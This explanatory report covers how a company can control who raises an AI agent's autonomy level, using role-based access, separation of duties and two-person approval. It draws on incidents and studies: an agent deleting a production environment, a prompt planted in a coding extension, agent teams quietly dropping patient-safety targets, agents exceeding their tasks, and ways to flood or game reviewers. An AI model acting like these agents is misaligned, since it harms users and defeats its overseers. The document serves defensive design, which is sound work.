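Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's shopping site, responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of the most important retail systems. Engineers had to document each change in an internal approval tool, get two people to review it and pass automated checks. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* quotes Business Insider as saying that some of the earlier failures happened because a rule that two people must authorise code changes was "either lacking or bypassed". Where people had bypassed the rule, the software would have to refuse changes that lacked a second approval, because announcing the rule again would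 not be enough.

Accounts differ on how far the new rules were a response to AI. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of a document for an internal meeting, reported that the draft named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents but that the reference was deleted before the meeting. Fortune (2026) reported that Treadwell also planned to make more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports both the reset and the denial.

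These accounts may be compatible. According to Business Insider, the reset covered changes to the chosen systems whether or not an engineer had used AI. That is probably the better rule, because a rule for AI-assisted changes alone would depend on engineers admitting they had used AI. Treadwell described the measures as temporary and promised longer-lasting safeguards.

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced AWS Greenlight for customers with similar worries about their own agents. It lets a company write rules for an agent and uses mathematical proofs to verify that the agent will stay within them, according to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026). This could improve on testing, which can cover only some situations. But people still have to write the right rules and control who can loosen them. The engineer's role in December 2025 allowed the deletion, so proving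 that Kiro had stayed within that role would not have revealed a problem.

### What so few cases can show

None of these incidents has been proven to be a malicious promotion. The xAI employee in February 2025 apparently meant to help. The motive behind the May edit is unknown, and that edit changed Grok's answers, not its autonomy level. No published account suggests that the Amazon engineer wanted an outage.

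In 2025, a malicious prompt turned up in the Amazon Q extension for the VS Code editor. According to TechTarget, AWS traced the problem to an access token (a digital key that software uses to log in) with overly broad permissions. The case shows that someone can exploit excess access to plant instructions for an AI tool, but it is not evidence that an employee deliberately removed review.

The known cases are also the ones that were hard to hide. Anyone on X could see Grok's replies, and the Kiro outage became public because people familiar with it talked to a newspaper. AWS publishes only about one full outage review a year, according to The Stack. If an insider promoted the payments agent for ten minutes and redirected one invoice, the public would see nothing, and the company might prefer not to disclose it. The lack of a proven case is therefore weak evidence of how often malicious promotions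 happen.

The incidents show that a review rule can fail even at companies with large engineering teams. xAI had a review process in May 2025, and Amazon's Kiro normally needed two approvals in December. Amazon said the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

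## Using roles to limit who can raise a level

If the reports about Amazon are right, how many people had to check Kiro's work in December 2025 depended on the role of the engineer running it. Role-based access control is the usual method for designing such roles. Montrieux and colleagues cite a survey in which half of 150 companies had adopted it by 2010. The payments company could use it to let the operator and the agent owner do their jobs but not raise the agent's level.

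### How role-based access control works

Ferraiolo and Kuhn, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed the model in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992). Many systems at the time let anyone who controlled a file give other people access to it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected that a company's data usually belongs to the company, not to the employees who work with it. A hospital doctor, for example, may prescribe medicine but has no authority to pass that right to a nurse.

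Their model has three rules. Users need an active role to do anything beyond logging in. They can activate only roles that the organisation has authorised for them. They can carry out a transaction (a program together with the data it works on) only if their active role includes it.

Restricting which transactions a person can perform is more precise than restricting which files they can access. A bank teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects one both need to read and write the same files, so file permissions can't distinguish between them. The bank can instead give each role a different program. Autonomy levels have the same problem, because lowering and raising a level both change the same stored value. If the payments operator can edit the settings file to lower the agent's level, he can also raise it, so he needs a program that only lowers the level rather than permission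 to edit the file.

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, divide RBAC into five parts.

| Part | Meaning | Example at the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| User | A person or, more broadly, an autonomous agent | The operator, or the payments agent itself |
| Role | A job function with its authority and responsibility | Approver |
| Permission | Approval for a kind of access to particular data or equipment | Lowering the level for address corrections |
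| Session | A period of use with some or all of a user's roles active | An approver logs in with only the right to read reports |
| Constraint | A rule about which combinations are acceptable | Nobody may be both agent owner and approver |

*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) combined the competing versions of role-based access control. According to NIST, the proposal became a US industry standard in 2004.

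Sandhu and colleagues point out that a security officer can configure RBAC in a way that violates the principles it supports. Their model also doesn't cover sequences of operations, so a company needs other software to ensure that a proposal comes before its approvals.

### Separation of duties and Barings Bank

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's example is a payment, which one person initiates and another authorises. Static separation bars anyone from holding both roles, while dynamic separation allows a person to hold both but not to authorise a payment they initiated.

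The static rule is easier to enforce because software only has to check who holds which roles. But Ferraiolo and Kuhn warn that it can be too rigid for a business and cost more than the losses it prevents. The dynamic rule is more flexible, but the software must also record who initiated each payment.

The 2001 proposal defines dynamic separation differently, as a limit on the roles that a user can activate in one session. A shop worker might be both a cashier and a supervisor who signs off corrections to a cashier's open drawer. She must close her drawer and drop the cashier role before she can act as supervisor. This limit works for a cash drawer but would fail for a promotion, because an agent owner who was also an approver could propose the promotion on Monday, log out, and approve it on Tuesday in a new session. The payments company therefore needs Ferraiolo and Kuhn's version, which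 compares the people involved in each request.

The collapse of the British bank Barings shows how much damage one person can do without such a rule. Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of its futures business in Singapore in 1992. He also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) explains that this allowed him to trade without authority, falsify the details and hide the losses in secret accounts. The losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. They stood at £827 million after the bank collapsed in February 1995, according to the Chancellor's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1995).

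In 1994 Barings' internal auditors recommended that Leeson give up the back office, but the bank did not act on the advice. The Independent's *I should have stopped Leeson, admits Barings director* reports that Leeson's boss later said in court that the chief executive had told him to concentrate on problems at another office. The group still had about £350 million of capital at the end of 1994, so the Reserve Bank of Australia thinks it might have survived if someone had discovered the losses then.

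A separate back office would probably have noticed trades that did not match its records, but only if its staff had looked. Barings managers in London believed they were lending clients more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral, and Hansard records that they did not question this obvious warning sign. Similarly, an approver who signs whatever the agent owner sends would provide no protection.

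Role inheritance can accidentally put someone in Leeson's position. In many RBAC systems, a senior role inherits every permission of the roles beneath it. If the finance director's role sits above both the agent owner and the approver, the director can do both jobs. Sandhu and colleagues let each organisation decide whether to accept this, while Ferraiolo and colleagues apply static separation to inherited roles too. The stricter rule is better for autonomy levels because executives who commit fraud tend to do the most damage.

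Separating duties can't stop people from conspiring. Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend giving the separate tasks to people with different skills or interests, which makes collusion less likely. At the payments company, at least one approver should come from outside the agent owner's team and gain nothing from the staff time saved by promoting the agent.

### Promotion as a permission

A permission simply called "change autonomy level" is too broad, because it would let the same person loosen review of postcodes and of bank account numbers. The company can instead define each promotion by three things: the agent, the action class and the target level. For example:

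approve (payments agent, name and address corrections, act and report)

Someone with this permission can approve that promotion but can't approve the same level for account-number changes, or "unattended" for anything.

The payments agent has two action classes if the company separates account numbers from names and addresses. Each class can be promoted to three of the four levels, so there are six possible promotions. The company might create approval permissions for only three of them: "act after approval" for both classes, and "act and report" for names and addresses. Nobody, including the approvers, could then make the other three promotions until someone changed the permissions. This is a much stronger limit than a policy that discourages those promotions.

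The number of permissions grows quickly. With 20 agents, ten action classes each and three target levels, there are 600 possible promotions. Montrieux and colleagues note that roles can be too coarse for fine distinctions, so organisations may invent roles that match no real job. Attribute-based access control avoids some of this by basing permissions on properties of the user, the resource and the situation. For example, one rule could let finance approvers promote any agent for any low-impact action class. But Montrieux and colleagues warn that such rules are more complex and can conflict. A mistake in the finance rule would also affect every agent. A company with one agent should probably list its permissions by hand.

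Demotion also needs an exact definition. For Shajari, one set of powers is no more permissive than another only if it is no more permissive in any respect. By that test, a change that restores review of addresses but ends review of account numbers is not a demotion. If software checked only whether some level had gone down, an operator could hide a promotion inside a change he was entitled to make.

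### Who may do what at the payments company

Besides the operator, the agent owner, the two approvers and the log keeper, the payments company needs one more person, an access administrator, who assigns people to roles.

| Task | Operator | Agent owner | Approver | Log keeper | Access administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the agent and review its corrections | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Propose a promotion | No | Yes | No | No | No |
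| Approve a promotion | No | No | One of two approvals | No | No |
| Demote the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Edit the definition of a level | No | Proposes the edit | One of two approvals | No | No |
| Read the log | Changes of level only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Administer the log | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Assign roles | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Nobody in the table can complete a promotion alone. The operator can only lower the level. The owner can propose a promotion but not approve it, and an approver can give one approval but can't start the process. The log keeper and the access administrator have no part in promotions, though the administrator could try to take part by assigning himself a role that does.

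Both approvals belong to the same role, so checking only roles would let one person approve twice. The software must also verify that the approvals came from different people. With that check, a promotion requires three people, the owner and two approvers.

Editing a level's definition needs the same approvals as a promotion. Otherwise an approver could end review by changing a level's rules without changing its name. The operator sees only part of the log because the rest might reveal which errors the company has planted to test reviewers.

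In the 2001 proposal, static separation consists of a set of roles and a number *n*, and nobody may hold *n* or more roles from the set. The payments company can put all five roles in the set and make *n* equal to 2, so that each person holds at most one. The rule doesn't stop an owner from deceiving both approvers with selected evidence, so the approvers still have to examine what they approve.

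### Whether Microsoft and AWS separate the permission

A company can follow this table only if its agent platform lets it grant these permissions separately. Microsoft's agent for IT incidents has three built-in user roles. According to Microsoft, a Reader can view incidents and logs, a Standard User can also request actions, and an Administrator can approve them. Companies set the run mode, which determines whether the agent asks before acting, separately for each scheduled task and response plan.

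None of the three roles exists just for changing the run mode. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* specifies that only Administrators can approve actions in review mode, and Microsoft lists no limits on what an Administrator can do. The person who approves the agent's actions can therefore presumably also turn off review. A company that wants different people to make those decisions should test whether this is possible before it uses the agent for anything important.

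The run mode and the separate approval policies that Microsoft describes for the agent's tools both affect when the agent needs approval. A company that restricted access to one of these settings could leave the other open.

Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service for building agents, combines the permissions more obviously. Developers can require a user's confirmation before the agent calls a function. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends this as protection against prompt injection, in which malicious instructions reach an agent through the data it reads. AWS's reference for developers shows that the requirement is a field in the function's description. A developer with permission to update the group containing that function can therefore remove the requirement. AWS's sample policy grants this permission along with permissions to create, change and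 delete agents.

A developer could also remove the confirmation by accident. AWS's *Modify an action group* warns that an update through the API overwrites every field, including those the developer did not mean to change. Someone who fixes a typo in a function's description and leaves out the confirmation field could switch off review without noticing.

The payments company could get around this by denying every developer the right to update the live agent. Developers would send their changes to a release program, which would compare the old and new versions. If a change removed a confirmation, the program would hold it until two approvers agreed. The people who maintain that program could still weaken it, so changes to it would need the same protection.

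### The agent's own identity

An agent should have its own account, with its own permissions. If it uses its operator's account, as Kiro did in December 2025, every new role given to the operator also gives the agent more power. The log also can't show whether the operator or the agent made a change.

A separate account creates a different risk. If the payments agent can change account numbers and obeys anyone who can send it a message, an employee with no access to supplier records could have the agent change them for him. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The software should therefore check the permissions of both the agent and the person making the request:

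effective authority = what the agent's account permits ∩ what the requester may ask for

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. Suppose the agent's account can change suppliers' names, addresses and account numbers but can't delete suppliers. An operator may delete suppliers and request changes to their names and addresses, but not to their account numbers. For that operator, the agent can change only names and addresses. Its autonomy level then determines which of those changes a person must approve beforehand.

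Microsoft also treats permission and approval as separate conditions, and its agent must meet both. In one of its examples, a Standard User asks for a fix to a faulty app but has no right to approve the fix. An Administrator approves the plan, and the agent carries it out using its own rights to the app.

Microsoft allows one exception. If the agent's account lacks the necessary permission, an Administrator can authorise the agent to complete one operation with the Administrator's credentials. Microsoft says the agent then goes back to its own account. Even when an incident triggers it automatically, an agent whose own account can only read still has to ask for this authorisation to do anything more. One-off authorisation is safer than giving the agent a powerful account permanently, although an Administrator who gets many such requests may stop reading them.

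Scheduled work has no requester when it runs. If the payments agent processes a queue every night, the software should apply the permissions of whoever created the schedule and check that this person still has them. Otherwise a former employee's schedule could keep running with authority that nobody now at the company would have approved.

An agent can also undermine separation of duties. Sandhu and colleagues warn that separation fails if one person has two user IDs, and an agent that obeys an approver is much like a second ID. If that agent could propose promotions, the approver could have it submit a request and then approve the request. The simplest solution is to give no agent the right to propose or approve promotions. If a company wants an agent to draft proposals, the software should treat each draft as the work of whoever instructed the agent.

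An action can pass every permission check and still be unwise. Shajari distinguishes access from justified authority, which can't rise above a ceiling set by the person or organisation that authorised the agent. Role-based access control (RBAC) can set that ceiling, and the evidence then determines how close to it the agent may operate.

### Least privilege and access that expires

Under least privilege, users get only the permissions they need for their job. For the payments agent, that means access to three kinds of field in the supplier table and none to payroll. Microsoft likewise advises starting with an agent that can act on a single resource. It recommends access to a whole subscription (the account that holds a company's cloud resources) only for development and testing.

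Some fixed limits apply at every autonomy level. Microsoft's agent checks for read-only locks before it modifies anything, and it can't change a locked resource, whatever its permissions or run mode. The payments company could use a similar lock for suppliers whose details should never change without a phone call. Someone has to be able to remove the lock, but it should not be the operator.

Least privilege also applies over time. In Sandhu and colleagues' model, users can leave a powerful role inactive until they need it. This protects against mistakes but not malice, because they can activate the role whenever they like. Granting the role only for a limited period is a stronger method. An engineer who needs full rights to the supplier table for four hours, three times a year, would then have them for 12 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.14% of the time.

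Giving engineers temporary access that expires greatly reduces the risk from forgotten permissions and stolen logins. It does less against a malicious engineer, who can choose when to report a fault and so get access, and who needs only minutes to change an account number. Someone else should therefore have to approve the access and check afterwards what the engineer did with it. Expiry can also interrupt a repair, so engineers need a quick way to request more time. If those requests are always granted automatically, the access becomes permanent in practice.

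### How people get round the roles

Permissions tend to pile up as people change jobs, because people usually complain when they lack access they need but rarely when they have too much. Ferraiolo and Kuhn present job changes as one of RBAC's strengths, since an administrator only has to remove one role and grant another, but this depends on the administrator removing the old role. Suppose the payments operator becomes the agent owner and later an approver, and keeps every role. She can then run the agent, propose its promotion and supply one of the two approvals.

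Static separation is the best remedy, because software can refuse to make her an approver until someone removes her old roles. It doesn't cover permissions she was given outside any role, which NIST calls a "loophole" in systems based on user groups. A regular review of everyone's access could find those, but Ferraiolo and colleagues made the function that lists all of a user's permissions optional, because some RBAC products did not have it. The company should check that its own system can produce this list, and should not assign the review to a busy manager who will approve it unread.

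Access administrators are harder to restrict. One could make himself an approver, approve a promotion and then remove himself from the role. Sandhu and colleagues propose keeping administrative roles separate from ordinary ones. If nobody may hold both kinds, administrators can manage permissions but not use them. But an administrator could still give the approver role to a friend or to an account under an invented name. The company should link every account to a staff record and have someone outside the IT department confirm each new approver.

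These checks only move the problem to whoever can change the rules for administrators. Sandhu and colleagues leave that power to a single chief security officer. For an autonomy level, two people should share it, and any use of it should appear in a log that neither can edit. The power to assign roles can also turn up where a company doesn't expect it. Microsoft requires whoever sets up its incident agent to have the right to assign roles across a subscription, and advises giving the agent as few permissions as possible. The company should also remove that right from the person who set up the agent once setup is finished.

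The role table can become irrelevant if there is another way to change the same setting. The payments company might protect its promotion form while an engineer can still edit the database where the form stores the level. Sandhu and colleagues note that RBAC can't enforce separation if two different permissions allow the same operation. The company can fix this by letting only one program write the level and having that program check the approvals. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) takes this further for the agent's own actions, with separate parts of the system to propose an action, decide on it, issue the authorisation and verify it before anything happens. Goujon has not yet tested this model, and it would be excessive for a single payments agent.

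To find ways around the role limits, a tester should log in under each role on a test system and try to raise the level by every available route, including the settings file, the prompt, the database and the agent's launch options. This test finds only the routes the tester thinks of, and a software update can add new ones, so the company should repeat it after major updates. The company should also have the software compare the live level with the last approved one every few minutes. This would detect a change made by an unknown route, though perhaps not before a fraudulent payment.

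Small teams may not have enough people for separate roles. Sandhu and colleagues make an exception for "the very smallest" organisations when they describe separating purchasing from paying. The payments company's table needs six people, but with dynamic separation three could be enough for promotions, since any of them could propose one and the other two could approve it. If one were on holiday, nobody could promote the agent, but it would simply stay at its current level. But three people who work side by side may find it awkward to refuse one another, since each will soon need a favour in return.

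A company with two people could ask its outside accountant to be the second approver. The accountant would be independent but might know little about the agent, and so would need a short, clear report of the evidence. If nobody suitable is available, the company can keep account-number changes at "act after approval" permanently and set the permissions on the agent's account so that it can't make them without approval.

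## Two-person approval of promotions

Two US officers have to turn their keys at the same moment to launch a Minuteman nuclear missile, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Banks apply the same principle when they give each of two employees half of a vault's combination. Software teams use a milder version, in which a second developer has to approve a change before it joins the main code.

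NIST calls two-person approval dual authorisation and recommends it as a protection against insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) applies it to the weights of advanced AI models (the numbers that store what a model has learned), partly because private companies can't vet their staff well enough to keep out a sophisticated adversary. The rule is easier to apply to promoting an agent than to launching a missile, because a promotion can nearly always wait a day or two while the approvers read the evidence.

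### From proposal to promotion

At the payments company, a promotion starts with a written proposal from the agent owner.

| Part of the proposal | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | The payments agent, with its current model version, prompts and permissions |
| Action class | Name and address corrections |
| Level | From "act after approval" to "act and report" |
| Evidence | An independent check of 149 randomly chosen corrections, with a link to the original records |
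| Expiry | 90 days after the promotion takes effect |

The software then freezes the text and computes a hash from it, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Each approval includes that hash. If the owner later changes "name and address corrections" to "all corrections", the hashes no longer match and the owner needs two new approvals.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which deals with approvals of single agent actions, explains why the link has to be so strict. An approval protects against a compromised agent only if the agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval "commits to exactly the action that executes". When the agent writes the text on the approval screen, the person approves a description that may be false. An approval that names only a tool or a session is also weak, because the agent can reuse it for another action.

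A dishonest agent owner could exploit the same gaps. He might email an approver to ask "OK to extend the address work, as we discussed?" and treat the reply as consent to unattended operation. The software should therefore compute the exact change to the stored setting and show it on the approval screen next to the owner's explanation.

Neither approver may be the person who wrote the proposal. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that AI agents rely on, similarly bars people from publishing versions they wrote, even if they have a reviewer's rights. It enforces this rule in the program that changes a document's status, not in the user interface, so users can't bypass it with altered software. The program that writes the autonomy level should make the same check.

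Once both approvers have agreed, the system changes the level itself. If it instead gave the owner temporary permission to edit the setting, the owner could choose "unattended" when the approvers had agreed only to "act and report". Goujon's architecture for agents guarantees that every action has a valid authorisation only if a working checkpoint covers every route to an action, the signing keys are safe, and the action carried out is identical to the one that was verified. These conditions apply to promotions too.

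Approval should also end if the circumstances change. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) requires fresh authorisation whenever the terms of an agent's action change. For a promotion, that would include a new model, an edited prompt, extra permissions for the agent's account, or a demotion while the proposal is waiting. The system has to check for these just before it changes the level, because the vendor might update the model an hour after the second approval. Unused approvals should lapse after a week so that an owner can't save them up in quiet times.

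### How much the second approver adds

Some organisations count the proposer as one of the two people, as software teams do when they require an author and one reviewer. Only the other person then checks a malicious proposer's promotion. If that person misses bad promotions 20% of the time, the malicious proposer's promotions pass 20% of the time.

If two other approvers each miss a problem 20% of the time and judge independently, a bad proposal gets past both 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But the second approver may see that a colleague has already agreed and follow. If that happens half the time, the second approver will approve a bad proposal that the first has approved with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The proposal then passes 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the time.

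| Approvers, not counting the proposer | Bad proposals that pass |
|---|---|
| One | 20% |
| Two, and the second always follows the first | 20% |
| Two, and the second follows half the time | 12% |
| Three, and each later one follows half the time | 7.2% |
| Two who judge independently | 4% |

If a company's second approver often follows the first, making their decisions independent would help more than adding a third approver with the same habit. The simplest way to do this is to hide each approver's decision until both have decided.

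The two approvers still aren't fully independent, because they both read the same file. Suppose 10% of bad proposals come with evidence falsified so well that nobody could tell from the file. If each approver misses 20% of bad proposals overall, two approvers who never speak to each other let through about 11% of them, and adding more approvers could not bring that below 10%. At least one approver should therefore get some evidence without the owner's help, for example by taking 20 corrections from the database and comparing them with the suppliers' letters.

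Experiments with pairs give little reason to assume that two people check independently. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes two aviation studies in which two-person teams noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In studies by other researchers, people verified automated decisions in a chemical plant less often when they had a partner, and in one study the pair together checked about as many decisions as one person alone. These pairs worked at the same time, so the effect may differ when one approver follows another.

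When two people must approve a promotion, each may check it less carefully because the other is also checking, which psychologists call social loafing. According to *Lean back or lean in?*, a study of teams of people and robots, social loafing becomes likely when nobody can trace the result to a particular member. Each approver should therefore record a separate decision with a reason, so that no promotion is recorded only as "approved by the committee".

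Hospitals have tried second checks on a large scale, with mixed results. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving patients opioids, staff completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. About half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other item. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a 30% lower risk of missed doses for prescriptions that staff had double-checked. But it cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer medication errors than one. Most of the studies in that review did not establish whether the two checks were independent, so they can't show whether an independent check is worth the extra work.

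### Collusion, pressure and larger groups

The two-person rule forces a lone insider to deceive two people or find an accomplice, who might report him. It offers much less protection once he has found one. In ACFE's fraud cases, the median loss was almost six times higher when three or more people took part than when one person acted alone. Some of that difference may be because larger thefts need more people.

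A corrupt owner who can choose the approvers will choose an accomplice. Suppose a company has five approvers, one of them corrupt. If the owner picks that one, only one honest approver reviews the proposal, and a bad proposal passes 20% of the time. If the software picks two approvers at random, it includes the corrupt one 40% of the time, and a bad proposal passes about 10% of the time. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, which random selection also does. The payments company has only two approvers, so it would have to train more before it could do either.

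Random selection of approvers fails if the owner can withdraw a proposal and draw new approvers. Even if the approvers are honest and independent, a proposal with a 4% chance of passing each time has a 34% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A resubmitted proposal should go back to the same two people, with the earlier rejection attached and the changes marked.

A manager can get around the two-person rule without bribing anyone, by telling both approvers that the finance director wants the promotion done by Friday. In the threat model by Ditz and colleagues, oversight staff normally take instructions from their superiors, so an improper instruction reaches them the same way as a proper one. At least one approver should report to a different manager than the agent owner does.

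The software could also tell the owner and the managers that a proposal has failed, without naming who refused. This conflicts slightly with making each approver answerable for a decision. The log could record both names, but the company would have to hide that entry from the owner, who can otherwise read the log. Even then, with only two approvers, a determined manager would soon work out who had refused.

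Adding approvers can let more bad proposals through if the approval rule is badly designed. Suppose the company sends every proposal to all five approvers and accepts it as soon as any two approve it. If each approver independently misses a bad proposal 20% of the time, at least two of them will miss it 26% of the time, which is worse than having one approver. Each extra approver gives the proposer another chance to get the two approvals needed.

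Requiring all five approvers to agree would stop nearly every bad proposal, but it would also stop many good ones. If each approver wrongly rejects 10% of good proposals, a five-person rule blocks 41% of them and a two-person rule blocks 19%. For most promotions, a sensible compromise is to assign two approvers and let either one stop the proposal.

### How carefully people check an agent's work

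The 20% miss rate is an assumption, and recent studies suggest it may be optimistic. These studies cover approvals of single actions or pieces of code, which happen far more often than promotions, so their figures are only a rough guide.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through one day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven served its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action, and they approved the seven that went too far 40% of the time. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport, which was fairly harmless, but 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet and 12 let it read private messages. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions,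 or about eight seconds each.

Another group wrote rules in advance for when the agent should act, ask first or never act. The rules covered four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and 81% of them were "ask". When the agent asked to take actions that went too far, this group approved 67% of them, far more than the people who had to approve everything. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who had banned a kind of action never saw those requests, and Yan recruited some of this group later. The result is still a warning for any company that feels safe because its agent asks first. People in all the groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that an approver is checking well.

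Nothing in Yan's simulation could harm the participants, and some may have wanted the agent to phone the airport. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports from real users about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

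*Habituation at the Gate* followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their first and last reviews. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about all code, though better agents could still account for part of the rise.

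Even an attentive expert can miss a subtle fault. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes a randomised study of 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with an AI's help. As the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy in steps from 90% to zero, the physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% remarked without prompting that the AI had got worse. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer did not help one group, who did worse than the others in the last stage. Hiding the first approver's decision from the second may therefore help less than the arithmetic suggests, although a colleague's opinion may influence people differently from an AI's.

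Promotions are rarer than actions, so the people who review them are less likely to tire. The simulation behind *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of requests and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 requests, a policy that referred every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones. The best policy referred 64% of actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. An approver who sees five proposals a quarter should never reach the limit, unless somebody floods the queue on purpose. In the same simulation, an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time under a policy that referred most routine actions. To guard against flooding, the company could limit how many promotions an owner may propose in a week.

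Approvers can lose their skill even when they have few proposals to review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. An approver who has not corrected a supplier record for two years may no longer recognise a suspicious one. The company could have each approver correct a few dozen records by hand every quarter.

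### Monitoring and testing the approvers

In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja propose measuring how long each reviewer takes to decide on a change to an agent's skills, how often they reject one, and how often they open the evidence. The warning signs are approvals within seconds, unopened evidence, and a quarter without a rejection. If a reviewer's record stays that poor, the system stops accepting unsupervised changes to the skill they review. Weber and Taneja have not tested whether this makes reviewers more careful.

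The measures take little effort to collect, but an approver who knows about them can satisfy them without thinking, by opening the evidence, waiting a few minutes and then approving. The rejection rate also means little when there are few proposals. If 10% of proposals deserve rejection and an approver sees five in a quarter, none will deserve rejection in 59% of quarters. Very fast decisions are probably the most useful warning, since nobody can read a serious proposal in 20 seconds. *Habituation at the Gate* suggests a second look at long runs of approvals from one reviewer, but the payments company's approvers would take years to build up a long run.

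Planted test proposals give better information. An internal auditor could write a proposal with a known flaw and send it through the normal process. For example, the evidence might come from an older model, the sample might contain only easy corrections, or an "address" class might include the field that holds the account number. A careful reader can find each of these flaws, and each resembles something a real insider might try.

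The company learns slowly from such tests. By the formula for clean runs, an approver has to catch 14 flawed proposals in a row before the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 20%, which takes over a year at one test a month. Even so, the company learns from a single miss that something is wrong, and an approver who knows that tests happen has a reason to read every proposal.

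The system must not carry out a test proposal, even if both approvers accept it. The auditor should register each test beforehand in a record that the owner can't see or change. Without that record, an insider whose fraudulent proposal failed could claim he was only testing the approvers.

### Whether an AI can be the second approver

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and both Claude Code and Codex can already use one for single actions.

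The most direct test is Anthropic's study of paid testers, in which auto mode stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. For a two-person rule, it also matters whether both reviewers miss the same commands, and in this study people and auto mode tended to. According to Anthropic, people stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. They would have stopped about 16 if their judgment had been independent of auto mode's. Together they stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the 89% that auto mode stopped alone.

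Blocking a dangerous command is a different task from noticing that an honest-looking report leaves out the bad batches, so the AI's 11% miss rate may not apply to promotions. If it did, the AI and a person who misses 20% would together let through only 2.2% of bad promotions, fewer than two people would, provided they judged independently. Anthropic has also tested auto mode against deliberate attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and it missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

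An insider has more ways to prepare for an AI approver than for a human one. He can try 50 versions of a proposal on a copy of the same model and submit the one that passes, whereas a colleague would become suspicious by the third. He can also try to gain access to the AI's prompt, because whoever can edit it controls the second approval. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the power to approve someone else's access. The payments company would have to restrict changes to the AI approver's prompt as tightly as changes to the autonomy level.

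There is also some evidence that AI agents loaf in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. Each had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to treat at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to meet both targets, and the researchers wanted to see which one the agents would sacrifice.

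The teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when one agent did. With an older model, Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it harmed patients or to try to repair it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

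Adding AI reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for overall safety, let it change any part of the work, and give the team a written safety specification. The same remedy worked best on a second task, recommending news articles, but the three behaviours explained less of the gap there. Each team ran on a single model, and all the models came from Anthropic, so Srinivasan and colleagues can't say whether a reviewer from another company would do better.

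The study did not test promotions or mixed teams of people and AI, but it suggests a danger for the payments company. An AI approver might confirm that the statistics in a proposal are correct and leave the wider question to the person, while the person assumes the AI has dealt with it.

For now, the AI should be an extra check that can stop a promotion but can't supply one of the two approvals. It could recalculate the error rate from the original records, confirm that the evidence describes the current model, and list every field the action class lets the agent change. It should preferably run on a different model from the payments agent.

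If the AI at the payments company objects, the promotion should also stop until somebody outside the owner's team has resolved the objection in writing, because the approvers might go ahead despite a warning. In one of Yan's groups, an AI decided which actions to refer to the participants. It referred all seven that went beyond the task, and the participants approved them 46% of the time.
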